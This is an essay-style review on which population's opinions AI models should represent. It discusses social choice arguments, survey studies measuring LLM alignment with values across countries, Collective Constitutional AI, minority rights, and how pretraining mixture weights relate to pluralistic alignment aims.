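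In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from the stakeholder population, which is everyone the system will affect. This choice has the best moral case because it leaves out nobody who bears the consequences. But hardly anyone could list these people before pretraining a general-purpose model. The model's answers about climate policy may affect people who are not yet born, and Conitzer and colleagues note that others would have to speak for small children and animals. The developer would also have to decide whether someone slightly affected counts as much as someone who could lose their home.

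Surveys measure the opinions of a country's adults better than those of any other population. These adults also live under the same laws and mostly vote in the same elections, which gives their collective opinion some political standing. Representing only them is harder to justify on immigration, because the sample leaves out the people a policy would keep out. The world's adults include those people, and counting everyone equally is an attractive principle for a model that people use everywhere. But if a Danish user asked about Danish alcohol laws, a model that answered with the world's opinion would mostly repeat the views of people who will never live under those laws.

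The developer could also use a different population for each context, such as Danish adults in Denmark and Jordanian adults in Jordan. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of diners who disagree about restaurants and split up so that nobody has to eat somewhere they dislike. They also warn that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily or conflict with one another. The hardest case for this approach is a gay user in a country where most adults condemn homosexuality, because a model adapted to that country would usually produce answers that condemn the user.

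 The developer would also have to work out the context, and a language is a poor guide to it when many countries share one.

### Whose surveyed values models match now

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models to give a percentage for each answer to 144 World Values Survey questions, and compared these percentages with the real answers in 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the United States and Chile (0.90 and 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match) and was furthest from Egypt and Myanmar (both 0.79). Although a Chinese company developed DeepSeek-R1, its score for China was 0.82, about the same as GPT-4's.

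These raw scores favour countries where opinion is evenly divided. Liu and colleagues also compared the average of all the human answers with each country's answers. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as this average did. It matched some developed countries better than the average did, but most countries, including Chile, worse. Liu and colleagues treat the average as the ideal target, but an average can count people equally or countries equally, and the three-country example shows how much this choice matters.

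Models told which country to represent still represent some countries more accurately than others. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had nine open models answer as members of 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries. Most models were more accurate for richer countries and those with wider internet use. More than 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans say they trust their family completely, but one model, GLM-4-9B, predicted about 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, its answers for Iraqis were closer to the real American answers than to the real Iraqi ones.

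Rich and poor countries differ in many ways, so this correlation does not show that a shortage of text caused the errors. Jian and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 2 that other developers had trained further on English mixed with one of six other languages. Average accuracy rose for all six language groups, but the gains were small and uneven. Across Arabic-speaking countries, the average gain was about 1.6%, and results ranged from a 1.2% loss in Jordan to a 3.4% gain in Morocco. More Arabic text did not bring the model closer to every Arabic-speaking population. These models received the extra text through continued pretraining, so the results give only a rough idea of what reweighting would do.

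The language of the prompt can greatly change a model's answer. When Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B whether Jordanians would put freedom or security first, it gave freedom a probability of 100% in English but gave security 79% in Arabic. In the survey, 90% of Jordanians chose security and 70% of Americans chose freedom. The mixture formula predicts a change like this, because an Arabic prompt is much more typical of Arabic sources.

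Changing only the language of the prompt had less effect on newer models. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 countries. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to those of the matching respondents, compared with an English prompt that named no country. The baseline distances were between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative numbers in the table mean the answers moved further away.

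| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction about someone else worked best for three of the four models. Even then, GPT-5.4 closed only about a fifth of the gap. No model could have closed all of it by choosing a single answer to each question, because people disagree on the answers. The gains were largest on religion and smaller or absent on trust in institutions.

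Liu and colleagues found that using the local language helped in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Their models stated percentages instead of choosing one answer, which may explain part of the disagreement. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) found that Google's Gemma models matched local values better as their language skills improved, but OpenAI's models did not consistently do so.

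A model can also represent a population well on average but less well on a sensitive subject. In *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026), which covers 12 Asian countries and territories, GPT-4o-Mini scored 95% for representativeness on questions that did not mention religion and 90% on those that did. The model also rated negative descriptions of India's Sunni and Shia Muslims, Jains and Parsis as more plausible than positive ones, but did the reverse for Hindus and Sikhs.

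### The argument from representation

The case for matching a population's opinions can be set out in four premises:

1. People ask models contested questions, and the answers influence what they think and do.
2. A developer has no special authority to settle those questions for everyone.
3. The members of the target population have equal claims to influence the answers.
4. A model respects those claims if it gives each answer as often as the population does.

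If all four are true, developers should make a model's answers match the population's.

Developers have publicly accepted something close to the second premise. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) states that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The third premise is a standard requirement in voting theory called anonymity, which means that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes depart from it, for example by giving more weight to experienced evaluators. That is reasonable for questions about drug side effects, but it is much harder to identify experts on whether abortion is wrong.

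The fourth premise is the weakest, because people may not want a model to repeat their opinions. The best evidence comes from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024), a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project that asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a list of principles for post-training. They then compared the resulting model with an otherwise identical one that used Anthropic's own principles.

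The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on it matched the opinions of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less well. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give opinions. So letting a sample of the public choose the rules made the model match public opinion slightly less well. The sample was not fully representative, since the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, but the result is still a serious problem for the idea that equal respect requires matching opinions.

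Other projects have asked the public about model behaviour. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans to rank priorities for making AI safe (*AI Risk Prioritization*), and OpenAI agreed to consider the results. In a 2025 study, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its written rules for model behaviour, and changed some rules where they disagreed.

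None of these projects asked people to choose a pretraining mixture, although Conitzer and colleagues say that methods for collective decisions could also apply to training data. They want the input to come naturally to people and to reveal their values. A vote on mixture weights would do neither, because few voters could know how another 4% of forum text would change the model. It would make more sense to ask the public how the model should behave and leave the search for weights to the developer.

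### Facts, rights and changing opinions

Suppose 10% of adults believe that the moon landings were faked. A model that matched the distribution of adults' beliefs would give that answer to one in ten users who asked, which is a bad result. Matching can also lose knowledge that a population has collectively. If 1,001 people each have an independent 60% chance of answering a factual question correctly, the majority will almost certainly be right, but a model that gives each answer as often as they do will be right only 60% of the time.

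Defenders of representation can limit it to questions that evidence cannot settle. This excludes questions such as whether the moon landings happened, but many political questions combine facts and values. Someone may oppose rent control because they think it reduces the supply of housing, and would support it if they thought otherwise. If a survey records only "oppose", the developer cannot correct the factual belief and keep the value.

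Majorities that would deny a minority's rights are a harder problem. If 70% of a country's adults wanted to bar members of a small religion from teaching, a matched model's answers would support the ban in seven out of ten conversations, including those with members of that religion. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model matched to a population will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

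Huang and colleagues tried to protect minorities by sorting participants into groups with similar voting patterns and multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose two thirds of participants belong to a group in which 90% agree with a statement, and the rest to a group in which 30% agree. Overall agreement is 70%, but the statement scores only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, far below the score of about 0.72 needed for inclusion. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the rates gives a large dissenting group something close to a veto, but the method found only two groups among the participants, and a religion with 1% of the population would probably not form a group of its own.

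A more direct reply is to rule out answers that violate basic rights and match public opinion only on the rest. In the teaching example, this leaves only one permitted answer, so public opinion plays no role. The hardest cases then depend on where the limits are set, and someone has to set them. A developer could take them from a national constitution or a human rights treaty, which have more authority than a company's preferences, but governments and courts disagree about how to apply such documents.

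Opinions also change. The World Values Survey answers behind most of these comparisons date from 2017 to 2022, so a model matched to them in 2026 could express views that the public has since abandoned. Newer surveys can fix that, but a deeper objection is that the current majority may be wrong. A model matched to American opinion in the 1930s would probably have told many married women not to take paid work. It would at least have expressed the dissenting view in proportion to its support, unlike a model that always sided with the majority. But if millions of people had consulted the matched model, it might also have slowed the change in opinion.

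Some of these problems would be smaller if the target were deliberated opinion, meaning what people think after hearing evidence and arguing with one another. Citizens' assemblies try to measure this by convening a representative group. But a random group of 150 people has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and no assembly could deliberate on the hundreds of questions in an opinion target. The organizers also choose the experts and reading material. Conitzer and colleagues raise a related worry that any attempt to correct people's stated preferences could be used to remove inconvenient views.

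### Four aims and what mixture weights can do for them

A model can represent a population without matching its answers. If 55% of the population supports rent control, for example, the model need not support it in 55% of its responses. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to reflect disagreement, and a developer can also have it decline to take sides.

- A model that matches the distribution supports rent control in 55% of its answers.
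- A model that presents the range of reasonable views explains the main positions in every answer. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- A model that adopts a requested perspective argues as a tenant or a free-market economist would when a user asks for that.
- A model that declines to take sides may supply facts but does not say whether rent control is a good idea.

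Mixture weights are most relevant when the aim is to match a population's opinions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest pretraining on more text from the target population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that base models partly match the opinions in their pretraining data. But people's writing can differ from their opinions, and post-training can undo the match. Matching is a sensible aim for simulating a survey, but a doubtful one for giving advice, because a user who asks once hears only one side. The balance exists only across thousands of conversations that the user never sees.

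When a model presents the range of reasonable views, each user sees the balance directly. The developer still has to decide which views are reasonable, and including too many creates a false balance on questions where the evidence is one-sided. The corpus also needs enough good text about each view for the model to explain it well. A position with 3% support might need far more than 3% of the text, so the best weights for presenting views could be poor weights for matching how common they are in the population. Post-training can teach a model to present several views, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes doing this with a single small model.

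To adopt a group's perspective, a model also needs knowledge of that group, and it can match the whole population's opinions without that knowledge. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other support an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall 50% right but misrepresents both groups. Upsampling a group's writing might help, though it is often easier to put the information in the prompt. When Jian and colleagues gave models a group's real answers to three related questions, accuracy usually improved, and for GLM-4-9B the relative variation in accuracy between countries fell by almost half.

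A model that declines to take sides seems closest to what the participants in Collective Constitutional AI wanted on political questions. This behavior depends mainly on post-training, but mixture weights could still matter. If someone asks the model for an essay on housing policy, the pretraining text may influence which arguments it includes and how well it makes them.
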